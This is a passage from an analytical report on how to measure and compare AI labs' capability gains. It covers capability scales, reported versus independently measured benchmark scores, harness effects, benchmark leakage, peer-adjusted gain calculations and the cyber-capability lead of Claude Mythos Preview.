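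Another common scale differs from the index in this way. The research group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people typically need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Linear progress on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. Both scales describe the same models, and there is no more reason to equate capability with one than with the other.

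The choice of benchmarks can also distort the trend. People design new tests to distinguish between current models, so the tests tend to cover whatever those models have begun to do well. If a new type of model is especially good at mathematics and coding, and most new benchmarks test those skills, the index will give more weight to the skills that are improving fastest. Its slope will then increase even if progress across all skills is steady. Labs that specialise in those skills will also appear to gain on other labs.

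The objection affects some claims much more than others:

| Claim | Does it require equal steps? |
|---|---|
| One model is more capable than another | No |
| A lab that started behind a rival and finished ahead gained more | No |
| A lab that was ahead at both dates gained more | Yes |
| A lab, or the whole field, doubled its pace | Yes |

Between July 2025 and July 2026, DeepSeek's score rose from 142.0 to 154.4 and xAI's from 146.9 to 153.9. DeepSeek started lower and finished higher, so it gained more on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. However, the final gap is only half a point, so it is uncertain whether DeepSeek really finished higher. OpenAI gained 14.2 points to DeepSeek's 12.4, but it was ahead at both dates, so a scale that shrinks differences between high scores could show DeepSeek gaining more.

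Claims about rates of progress are the most sensitive to the choice of scale. Leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced that month. The ratio between those rates depends on the scale, and so does the conclusion in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that three of four measures accelerated. A sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the scale than a gradual one, because the scale would have to bend at exactly that level of capability. A change in the benchmarks at around the same time could cause such a bend.

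Measuring gaps in time rather than points avoids much of the problem. DeepSeek's best model in July 2026 had an index of 154.4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model from any lab to exceed that level, on December 11, 2025, so DeepSeek was between seven and eight months behind. Stretching or compressing the scale would change both models' numbers but not the date the leading lab passed DeepSeek's level. The uncertainty in DeepSeek's index widens the estimate to about 6 to 8.5 months.

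This works only for labs that are behind. When a model sets a new record, no other lab has already reached the same level. Estimating its lead in months then requires extending the trend line into the future, and the estimate again depends on the scale on which the line is drawn.

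## Whether reported gains hold when others measure them

A comparison between labs is only as reliable as its scores, and developers produce many of those themselves. On question-and-answer tests, outside testers usually get about the same results as the developers. On coding and agent benchmarks, where a model carries out a task with software tools, scores for the same model can differ by ten points or more, largely because testers set the model up differently.

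### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight labs and compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with the reported ones:

| Model | Reported | Epoch AI | Gap | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
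| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

For each model, Epoch AI calculated the gap between the reported score and the score it measured itself, then divided that gap by the standard error of its own measurement. A gap of about two standard errors would have counted as significant, but none exceeded one. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement of scores is rare.

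However, the test could only have detected large overstatements. With these standard errors, a reported score had to be roughly 4 to 6 points too high for the gap to be significant. Six of the eight reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's. The Mistral score comes from an outside evaluator because Mistral published none. For the other seven models, the reported scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a standard error of about 1.0. This is compatible with no overstatement, and an average overstatement of more than about three points is unlikely.

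The standard errors are probably too large for comparing Epoch AI's scores with the developers' scores. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and most of the uncertainty in a score comes from which questions the test happens to include. Epoch AI and the developers used the same questions, so this uncertainty affects both scores alike. Comparing the answers question by question would reveal much smaller discrepancies, but developers would have to publish their models' answers.

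If every developer overstated its score by the same amount, comparisons between labs would still be right. Among the seven models, the gap between reported and independently measured scores ranges from −0.2 to +2.8 points, so differences in reporting could create or hide a lead of up to three points, more than the 1.4 points GPT-6 Astra gained on this benchmark.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) also finds that its own scores on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA differ only slightly from published ones.

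### Harness, effort and version

A literature search found no similar model-by-model comparison for coding or agent benchmarks in 2026. But there is good evidence on how much these scores depend on the harness (or scaffold), the software that gives a model its tools, selects the text it receives, and controls when it retries or stops.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, a gain of 0.38 logits with no change to the model. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. These differences are larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers routinely present as meaningful advances.

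The effect is sometimes smaller. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that the choice of harness changed the pass rate by at most 8 points, although it changed the cost of the text the model processed by a factor of 40. By contrast, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that on τ-bench, where agents deal with simulated users, changing only the harness moved one model's score by up to 26.7 points and changed how the models ranked. But each combination of model and harness had only 15 tasks, so 26.7 points is a difference of four tasks.

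Even the same model in the same harness can get different scores. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites more than 200,000 runs by the company AI21, in which computing resources and random seeds materially affected the pass rate.

Two testers can therefore report different scores in good faith. A programmer who uses Claude Code benefits from its harness, so the higher score is the relevant one for them. A standard harness is better for comparing models, though it may suit some models more than others.

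Even in independent evaluations, scores can rise because the harness improved rather than the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after the organisation upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch AI retested key models and now leaves the older results out of its default chart.

The choice of tasks seems to matter less. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch AI uses 484. Leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch AI excludes would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

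Developers and outside testers also often report different scores because they use different effort settings. If a developer quotes the best score at any setting and a tester runs the default, the tester will probably get a lower score. Epoch AI's capability index uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings, so a model's index can combine results that no single setting achieves.

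Developers also sometimes release a new version of a model under an old name. Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 for the June 2024 version and 1.97 for the October 2024 version, a difference of about three and a half months of progress at their long-run rate. A tester who ran the October version and compared the results with the scores Anthropic announced in June might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had understated them.

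### Which scores labs publish

A lab's reported lead over its rivals also depends on where it got the rivals' scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 8 of them, the developers tested the rival models themselves in one common setup. In 22, they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, so part of any lead may come from differences in testing. Only 8 of the 40 reports included any evaluation by a third party.

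Accurate scores can still mislead if a lab publishes only the best ones. Suppose a new model's true gain is 0.4 logits on each of ten benchmarks, and chance shifts individual results by about 0.2 logits. If the lab publishes the best three, their average gain will be about 0.6 logits. An independent rerun of those three would show a gain of about 0.4. But if the model's true gain was 0.6 on those three benchmarks and less on the others, a rerun would confirm the published figures. Only results from the other seven would show that the model improved less on them.

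Data from Baack and colleagues suggest that labs have plenty of room to choose which benchmarks to highlight. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in only 24.5% of the release announcements, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks it had created.

Criticism of a benchmark doesn't seem to discourage labs from using it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 came after that report.

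Baack and colleagues recorded what labs highlighted, and nobody outside the labs knows which results the labs left out. The data therefore can't show how much this selection raises the average published gain. The data also exclude the longer technical documents that accompany many releases, where labs may publish less flattering results.

### A test for benchmark gaming

Ho and colleagues looked for signs that labs prepare for the benchmarks they publicise, but the gap they found between publicised and unpublicised benchmarks was too small to be significant. To keep the two sets similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine publicised and ten unpublicised. They put one benchmark in both sets to fix a common scale, and repeated the calculation using each benchmark in turn as the shared one.

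On average, estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised set, equivalent to roughly two to two and a half months of progress. The researchers also split the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each choice of common benchmark. Between 10% and 37% of these random splits produced a gap at least as large, depending on which common benchmark was used.

With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the random gaps are roughly normally distributed, the real gap would have had to reach about 0.2 units, or around four months of progress, to be significant.

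A more basic problem is that the scale's formula, σ(α(C − D)), depends on a model's capability only relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1, and two models with capabilities of 2 and 4 score 27% and 73% on it. If preparation adds one unit to both models' performance on this benchmark, they will score 50% and 88%. Lowering the benchmark's difficulty to 2 fits these scores perfectly without changing either capability. The test can therefore barely detect inflation that raises every model equally, so the small gap is weaker evidence against widespread inflation than it seems.

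The test could also miss inflation at a single lab, because it averages over all models. If one lab prepared heavily and the other seven did not, the average gap would be small. Such inflation is even harder to detect because a benchmark counts as publicised even if seven of the eight labs ignored it. Practice for a publicised coding test may also raise scores on similar unpublicised tests, which would narrow the gap.

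### Leaked and faulty coding tasks

In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real bugs in public software projects, and hidden tests check its fixes. Labs routinely included their scores in release announcements until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting them and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

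Faulty tasks lower scores. Software engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark), such as tests that require a function name missing from the task description. The best score had already reached 80.9%, so these faults left little room for legitimate progress.

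Leaked solutions raise scores, and the benchmark's projects and their fixes are public code of the kind many labs train on. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns to find out what they had memorised. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best score from any lab had risen in the previous six months.

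OpenAI did not measure how many points the leaks added to each model's score. Some of the tasks had leaked to models from all three labs, so at least part of the inflation was probably shared and would cancel out in a comparison with peers. But if many more tasks had leaked to one lab's new model than to its rivals, the extra inflation would look like the lab's own advance.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that advice too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If models failed every broken task, no score could exceed about 70%, but leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete fixes pass, but the reviews put these at only 4% to 9% of the benchmark. Models must therefore be passing some tasks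 that reviewers considered unfair. They may be guessing the hidden requirements or remembering the original code, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

### Dropping suspect benchmarks

One response to possible leaks is to remove the affected benchmarks and see what changes. Zhu (2026) did this in *The Price of Intelligence* with a capability scale covering 782 models, which he used to estimate how quickly AI is getting cheaper. Ten benchmarks link the older and newer parts of the scale, and developers supplied 40% of the scores on those ten.

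For nine of the ten benchmarks, Zhu could check whether models from different years scored differently despite having the same estimated capability. This could happen if newer models had trained on the questions. Six benchmarks showed such differences, although models from different years also differ in other ways that could explain them.

Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. Without them, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.55 standard deviations between January 2025 and July 2026, compared with 1.48 when Zhu used all ten. But the estimated fall in the price of a given level of capability shrank from 59% a year to 32%.

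The price estimate changed because it depends on how much more customers pay for a more capable model. Without the six benchmarks, the premium for one extra standard deviation of capability fell by about half, so the calculation put a lower value on the same average improvement. The annual price fall shrank only from 40% to 29% under the method Zhu had chosen in advance for handling measurement error, and that difference could be due to chance.

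The result is partly reassuring for comparisons of labs, because the average rise in capability held up. But while the ranking of models stayed almost the same, the gaps between them changed enough to matter for prices. A lab's advance over its peers is also a gap, so agreement about which lab is ahead does not establish how far ahead it is.

### Training every model before the test

A developer can also raise a score by training a model on tasks similar to the test, without using any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025) that it distorts comparisons between models. They propose giving every model the same training on such tasks before testing it.

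One study compared 56 open-weight models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before running MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before running GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, which was indistinguishable from zero.

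Two further experiments support their explanation. When the researchers gave the extra training only to copies of the older models, those copies gained 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, close to the newer models' original lead. The newer models had no lead on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, but did much better than the older ones after the researchers rewrote these tests in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Memorising the questions should have helped in the original format too, so practice with multiple-choice tests is the more likely explanation.

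Some of this inflation came from changes that many developers made over the same period, and a peer comparison would remove that part. But certain families of models also looked much better than others until every model was given the same practice. Subtracting a peer average would have counted that apparent lead as an advance, whereas giving every model the same practice removes both kinds of inflation.

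Giving every model the same extra training before testing also makes benchmarks agree more on how models rank. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before the extra training and about 88% of the time afterwards.

The method needs suitable practice material, and the choice of material can greatly affect scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the material used. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question, then on the test's other questions, where it gets a reward for giving its most common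 answer across repeated attempts.

In Wang and Heckel's experiment, models that developers had specially trained for reasoning started an average of 27 points ahead of the original model. This lead nearly vanished after every model went through the procedure, but models that had learned from the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, kept an advantage.

Wang and Heckel infer that much of the original lead came from familiarity with the tasks. However, their procedure uses reinforcement learning, which many of the developers whose models they tested had also used. The original model may have caught up because it received similar training, in which case the developers' gains were real but easy to reproduce. A customer who uses a model without further training also benefits from any preparation it already has.

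Equal practice is therefore more useful for assigning credit than for choosing a product. Outsiders can't freely apply it to the leading commercial models, because they would have to train the models themselves. Zhang and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and Wang and Heckel's main experiments used models with 1.5 and 7 billion.

### The missing study

A brief literature search found no study of whether the labs that report the largest gains over their peers also show the largest gains when someone else measures them later. Such a study would settle much of this, and it would be the counterpart of Liu's regression of live returns on backtested ones.

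Each observation would be one lab's new flagship model on one benchmark. The reported margin is the lab's reported gain over its previous flagship, in logits, minus the leave-one-out mean of its rivals' reported gains over the same months. Within six months of the release, while all the models are still available, an outside tester would run every lab's old and new models in one harness, with the same versions and comparable effort settings. The study would then fit this line:

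independent margin = a + b × reported margin + error

The tester should use both the public questions and a second set that no developer has seen. Ideally, the second set would be a random half of the benchmark's questions that its makers kept secret from the start, since it would be about as hard as the public half. Newly written questions might spread the models' scores further apart or closer together, which would change b even if every reported score was accurate.

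Honest reporting would not produce a b of 1, because chance errors in the reported margins pull it towards zero. Suppose true margins vary between releases with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then b would be 0.09/(0.09 + 0.04), or about 0.7. The tester could estimate the size of the errors from repeated runs and adjust this prediction. With the numbers in the example, the competing views predict the following results on the secret questions:

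| View | Average gain across labs | b |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gains are accurate apart from chance | As large as reported | About 0.7 |
| All labs' gains are inflated by the same amount | Smaller than reported | About 0.7 |
| Inflation varies between labs as much as true margins do | Smaller than reported | About 0.4 |
| Reported margins are only chance | As large as reported | About 0 |

The regression alone can't distinguish the first two views, so the tester must also publish the average gains. If b were about 0.7 on the public questions and much lower on the secret ones, leaked questions would be the likely cause of the inflation. A low b on both would suggest differences in reporting or test conditions. To detect selective reporting, the tester would also need to run benchmarks that the labs had not highlighted and check whether the margins were smaller.

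Such a study would need about 36 independent observations, which would give b a standard error of about 0.12, just small enough to distinguish 0.7 from 0.4. Six labs that each released two flagship models a year would take three years to provide 36 releases. Using several benchmarks per release would help somewhat, but errors in one model's results tend to be correlated. Different labs' margins are also linked, because a large gain at one lab lowers the margins of all the others.

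Using each lab's next model as the outcome would test whether leads persist, not whether the reported gains were accurate. A lab could report its margin accurately and still fall behind with its next release.

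## Calculating a peer-adjusted gain

With comparable scores, a peer-adjusted gain takes only a few subtractions. The harder decisions come first: which baseline fits the question, and which models count as peers. Suppose a lab called Westmere raises its score on a 500-question benchmark from 60% to 78% in eight months, while three rivals also release new models:

| Lab | Old model | New model | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
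|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westmere | 60% | 78% | 18 | 0.86 |
| Rival A | 58% | 74% | 16 | 0.72 |
| Rival B | 55% | 70% | 15 | 0.65 |
| Rival C | 62% | 76% | 14 | 0.66 |

The leave-one-out mean is the average of the three rivals' gains, 0.68 logits. Subtracting it from Westmere's 0.86 leaves an own advance of 0.18, about a fifth of the gain. The rivals improved by 0.68/8, or 0.085 logits a month, so Westmere's advance is worth roughly two months of the shared trend. (It includes the effect of any extra computing power, which takes a separate adjustment to remove.)

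### Four baselines

The same scores give different results with other baselines:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Westmere's result |
|---|---|---|
| Its own previous model | How much better is the lab's model than its last one? | 0.86 logits better |
| The best rival | Is this the best model available now? | 0.11 logits ahead of Rival C |
| Leave-one-out mean of rivals' gains | Did the lab gain more than its peers? | 0.18 logits more |
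| A trend line | How early did a model reach this level? | 3 months ahead |

The first row is relevant to a customer deciding whether to upgrade from Westmere's old model, and the second to a customer with no supplier yet. Using the best rival's score sets the baseline slightly too high, because the highest of several noisy scores usually overstates the model's true level. If three rivals were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.10 logits, the best of the three scores would overstate their true level by about 0.08 logits on average.

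A trend line helps when rivals' release dates differ from the lab's. Here, a line through the rivals' average logits rises from 0.34 to 1.02 over the eight months. Westmere's new model is 0.25 above the end of the line, and dividing by the slope of 0.085 a month gives three months. But Westmere's old model was already 0.07 above the line, or 0.8 months ahead, so only the other 2.2 months are new. "Months ahead" therefore includes any lead the lab already had, while the leave-one-out comparison measures only the change in that lead.

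The result also depends on whose models the trend line is drawn through. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published its own version of a capability index. According to *How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis from the following month, the model was five to seven months ahead of a line through Anthropic's earlier models. After converting the model's value to Epoch AI's scale, the blog compared it with the leading models from all labs and found it 1.6 months ahead, with a range from one month behind to four months ahead. Much of the model's lead over Anthropic's own trend seems to have come from Anthropic catching up with other labs.

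### Choosing the peers

Peer models need to run in the same harness as the model under review, because changing only the harness moved Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by 0.38 logits, twice Westmere's whole advance.

Effort settings can matter even more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's report on its model family, gives the larger model's scores in three reasoning modes, which were 72.9%, 89.1% and 90.1% on GPQA Diamond and 73.6%, 79.4% and 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The range on GPQA Diamond is 1.2 logits, more than Westmere gained in eight months. Using every model's highest setting is a reasonable rule, but the highest setting doesn't always give the highest score. On OpenRCA, a test of diagnosing software failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 27.9% at high effort and 26.4% at maximum effort, according to Anthropic's system card.

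Comparing models at equal effort, measured in tokens (short pieces of text), can give a different result from comparing them at equal cost. *How good is Mythos?* put the price per token of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a quarter to a fifth of Mythos Preview's. Giving both models the same number of tokens shows which is more capable with that much text, while an equal budget favours GPT-5.5 because the same money buys more of its tokens. A tight token limit can also hide progress, since newer models tend to make better use of a large allowance.

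A model that learned from the outputs of the model under review is a poor peer, because some of its progress came from the lab under review. This effect can be large. In an experiment reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained its V2.5 model on material generated with the help of its stronger R1 model. The score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, or 0.52 logits. If one of Westmere's rivals had learned from Westmere's model in this way, subtracting the rival's gain would penalise Westmere for being copied.

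The analyst should fix the window before looking at the scores, because anyone who chose the end date afterwards could change the result. Suppose Rival A releases another model a month after the eight-month window closes, and it scores 80%. Extending the window to include it raises the rivals' average gain to 0.79 logits and cuts Westmere's advance from 0.18 to 0.07. If the rivals' releases are spaced differently from Westmere's, the analyst should also convert their gains to a common length of time. For example, a gain of 0.50 logits in six months becomes 0.67 over eight.

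The window also needs a single definition of release date. *How good is Mythos?* dated other models from general availability but Mythos Preview from its announcement, since only selected partners could use it. Dating Mythos Preview from general availability instead would shorten its lead by the time between the two dates.

Each lab should count once, or a lab with many releases will dominate the average. Dropping each rival in turn then shows how much the result depends on any one of them. Westmere's advance is 0.21 without Rival A, 0.17 without Rival B and 0.18 without Rival C, so no single rival accounts for the result.

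### How uncertain the remainder is

A score based on 500 questions is only an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind. For a score p on n questions, the standard error in logits is approximately

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

This gives 0.091 for Westmere's old model and 0.108 for its new one. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gain is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two figures, or 0.14. That is nearly as large as the 0.18 advance, before counting any error in the rivals' scores.

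The same calculation gives each rival's gain an error of 0.13 or 0.14, and averaging three rivals' gains reduces the error to 0.08. The error of Westmere's advance is therefore √(0.14² + 0.08²), or 0.16. A 95% interval runs from −0.13 to +0.50 logits, or from about a month and a half behind the shared trend to six months ahead. The 18-point gain is real, but it's unclear whether Westmere outpaced its rivals.

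This calculation assumes that each model answered a different random set of questions. Usually they all answer the same ones, so most of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for comparing two models, A and B, on the same questions:

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation

The correlation measures how much the models tend to succeed on the same questions. If it is 0.5 between every pair of models, the error of Westmere's own gain falls from 0.14 to 0.10, and the error of its advance falls from 0.16 to 0.11. Few labs publish the question-level results needed to calculate the correlation.

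More benchmarks help as well, though less than the number of questions suggests. Westmere's true advance probably differs from one benchmark to another, and extra questions on the same benchmark can't average those differences out:

| Measurement | Standard error of the advance | 95% interval around 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark, different questions for each model | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.50 |
| One benchmark, same questions for all models | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.41 |
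| Five such benchmarks, same true advance on each | 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Five such benchmarks, true advance varying by 0.15 (one standard deviation) | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

Even the last row depends on the five benchmarks being a fair sample of the skills in question, which they would not be if Westmere had picked them for its announcement.

Another way to reduce the error is to ask each question several times, because a model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest difference between two models that the test can reliably detect falls from 12.9 points with one answer per question to 6.8 with ten. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 because of a mistake in the covariance.) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds a larger improvement on a test of 164 questions, where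 averaging the answers cut the standard error of a comparison on the same questions from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

However, a model's answers to the same question are correlated, even when the question is translated into different languages, so treating them as independent understates the standard error. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one. Such underestimates may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

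Testing Westmere against each rival separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. With three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 14%. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every pair of models, including pairs that the user might prefer not to report. In one of its methods, the strongest of three results must be significant at the 1.7% level instead of the 5% level. Choosing a single comparison with the rivals' mean in advance avoids the problem.

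Finally, three rivals may not represent the field. If labs' true gains vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 logits, using the average of three to estimate the shared trend adds an error of 0.09 logits. This error doesn't matter if the only question is whether Westmere beat these three.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber trend

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined whether the model really was far ahead. Epoch collected results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It combined the results into one index, using a modified version of the method behind its general capability index. It then plotted the models by release date and measured how far each new one lay above the straight-line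 trend since early 2025.

By this measure, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released soon afterwards, was three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI measured both models from the same line, so an error in the line would move both estimates in the same direction. The overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't show that the two models might be equal.

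The interval for Mythos Preview extends further above the estimate than below it, as expected when dividing by an uncertain slope. For example, a model seven points above a line that rises one point a month is seven months ahead. The lead would be ten months if the line actually rises 0.7 points a month, and about 5.4 months if it rises 1.3.

*How good is Mythos?* had reached a very different answer a month earlier. It fitted a line in logits to the best earlier scores on each cyber benchmark with enough data, estimated how many months ahead each model was, and took the median across benchmarks. Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. The optimistic ends of the ranges were only 2.6 and 4.8 months, respectively. The blog concluded that the two models were essentially tied.

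The difference arises partly because some of the early results came from an unfinished model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested an early checkpoint, a version saved before training or refinement was complete. That version finished "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and never finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 then finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, and suggested that cyber defenders' head start was disappearing.

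The AI Security Institute later received a newer checkpoint. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5's figure for "The Last Ones" was now 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, since two models that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But with the new results, the earlier reason for calling the models tied no longer holds.

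The other reason is that several benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. On CyberGym, where a model must crash a program by exploiting a described flaw, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treated CyberGym as unsaturated and as its strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, and suspected that the real ceiling was lower still. A lower ceiling changes the meaning of the gap:

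| Highest achievable score | Gap between 83.1% and 81.8% in logits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.12 |
| 85% | 0.54 |

The last row is only an illustration, but it shows how a large difference in ability could produce a gap of just 1.3 points. Converting to logits with the right ceiling would not reliably recover that difference, because with 1,507 tasks the gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone, if the two models' errors are independent.

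The AI Security Institute's shorter tasks had the same problem. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five, even though the institute limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates were too high to estimate how long a task the models could handle.

The gap became visible on newer and harder benchmarks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to these two, the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench. An index gives such tests more influence than a median across benchmarks does, because a median largely ignores a few very large leads. Epoch AI's website now gives a model an index for a field only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

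The cyber index breaks some of the rules for choosing peers. It combines benchmarks that count only a model's first attempt with others that allow 8, 12 or 16 attempts. Some scores come from the developers. Epoch AI read others off published charts, and it inferred Mythos Preview's 100% on SCONE-Bench from a remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. These problems make the exact figure of seven months doubtful, but they would need to be severe to erase a lead that appears on several unsaturated tests.

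There is less evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, when companies were using the model to secure their software. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending, so this comparison fails the rule of equal effort. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

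A seven-month lead over the trend also doesn't mean that rivals need seven months to catch up, because a rival can beat the trend too. According to Axios, Anthropic had expected other companies to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI found that both models were very large leaps over the earlier trend.

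### Amin's split of coding and science scores

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, by Adil Amin, also divides scores into a common trend and a remainder for each release. It uses two scores per model, for coding (SWE-bench Verified) and science (GPQA Diamond), from 34 models released by ten labs between June 2024 and March 2026. A straight line predicts the science score from the coding score:

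expected GPQA Diamond = 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified + 46.4

The remainder is the actual science score minus the score the line predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on coding, so the line predicts 87.8% on science. The model scored 91.3%, so its remainder is +3.5 percentage points.

This remainder measures a model's balance between coding and science. It can't show whether a lab is ahead of its peers, because the line relates one skill to the other and contains no dates. OpenAI's o3 has a remainder of +5.8 and Claude Opus 4.7 has one of +2.9, although Opus 4.7 is better at both coding (87.6% against 69.1%) and science (94.2% against 87.7%). If a lab's coding score rises and its science score stays the same, its remainder falls.

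The remainder is imprecise even as a measure of balance. The 95% prediction interval extends 16.2 points either side of the line, and only one of the 34 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, falls outside it. Amin flags remainders above 10 points in either direction as a sign that a lab has shifted its emphasis. Eight models pass that threshold, about as many as a bell curve with the same spread would produce. Amin also reports that five later models fell within the interval, but this is an easy test to pass because the interval is 32 points wide.

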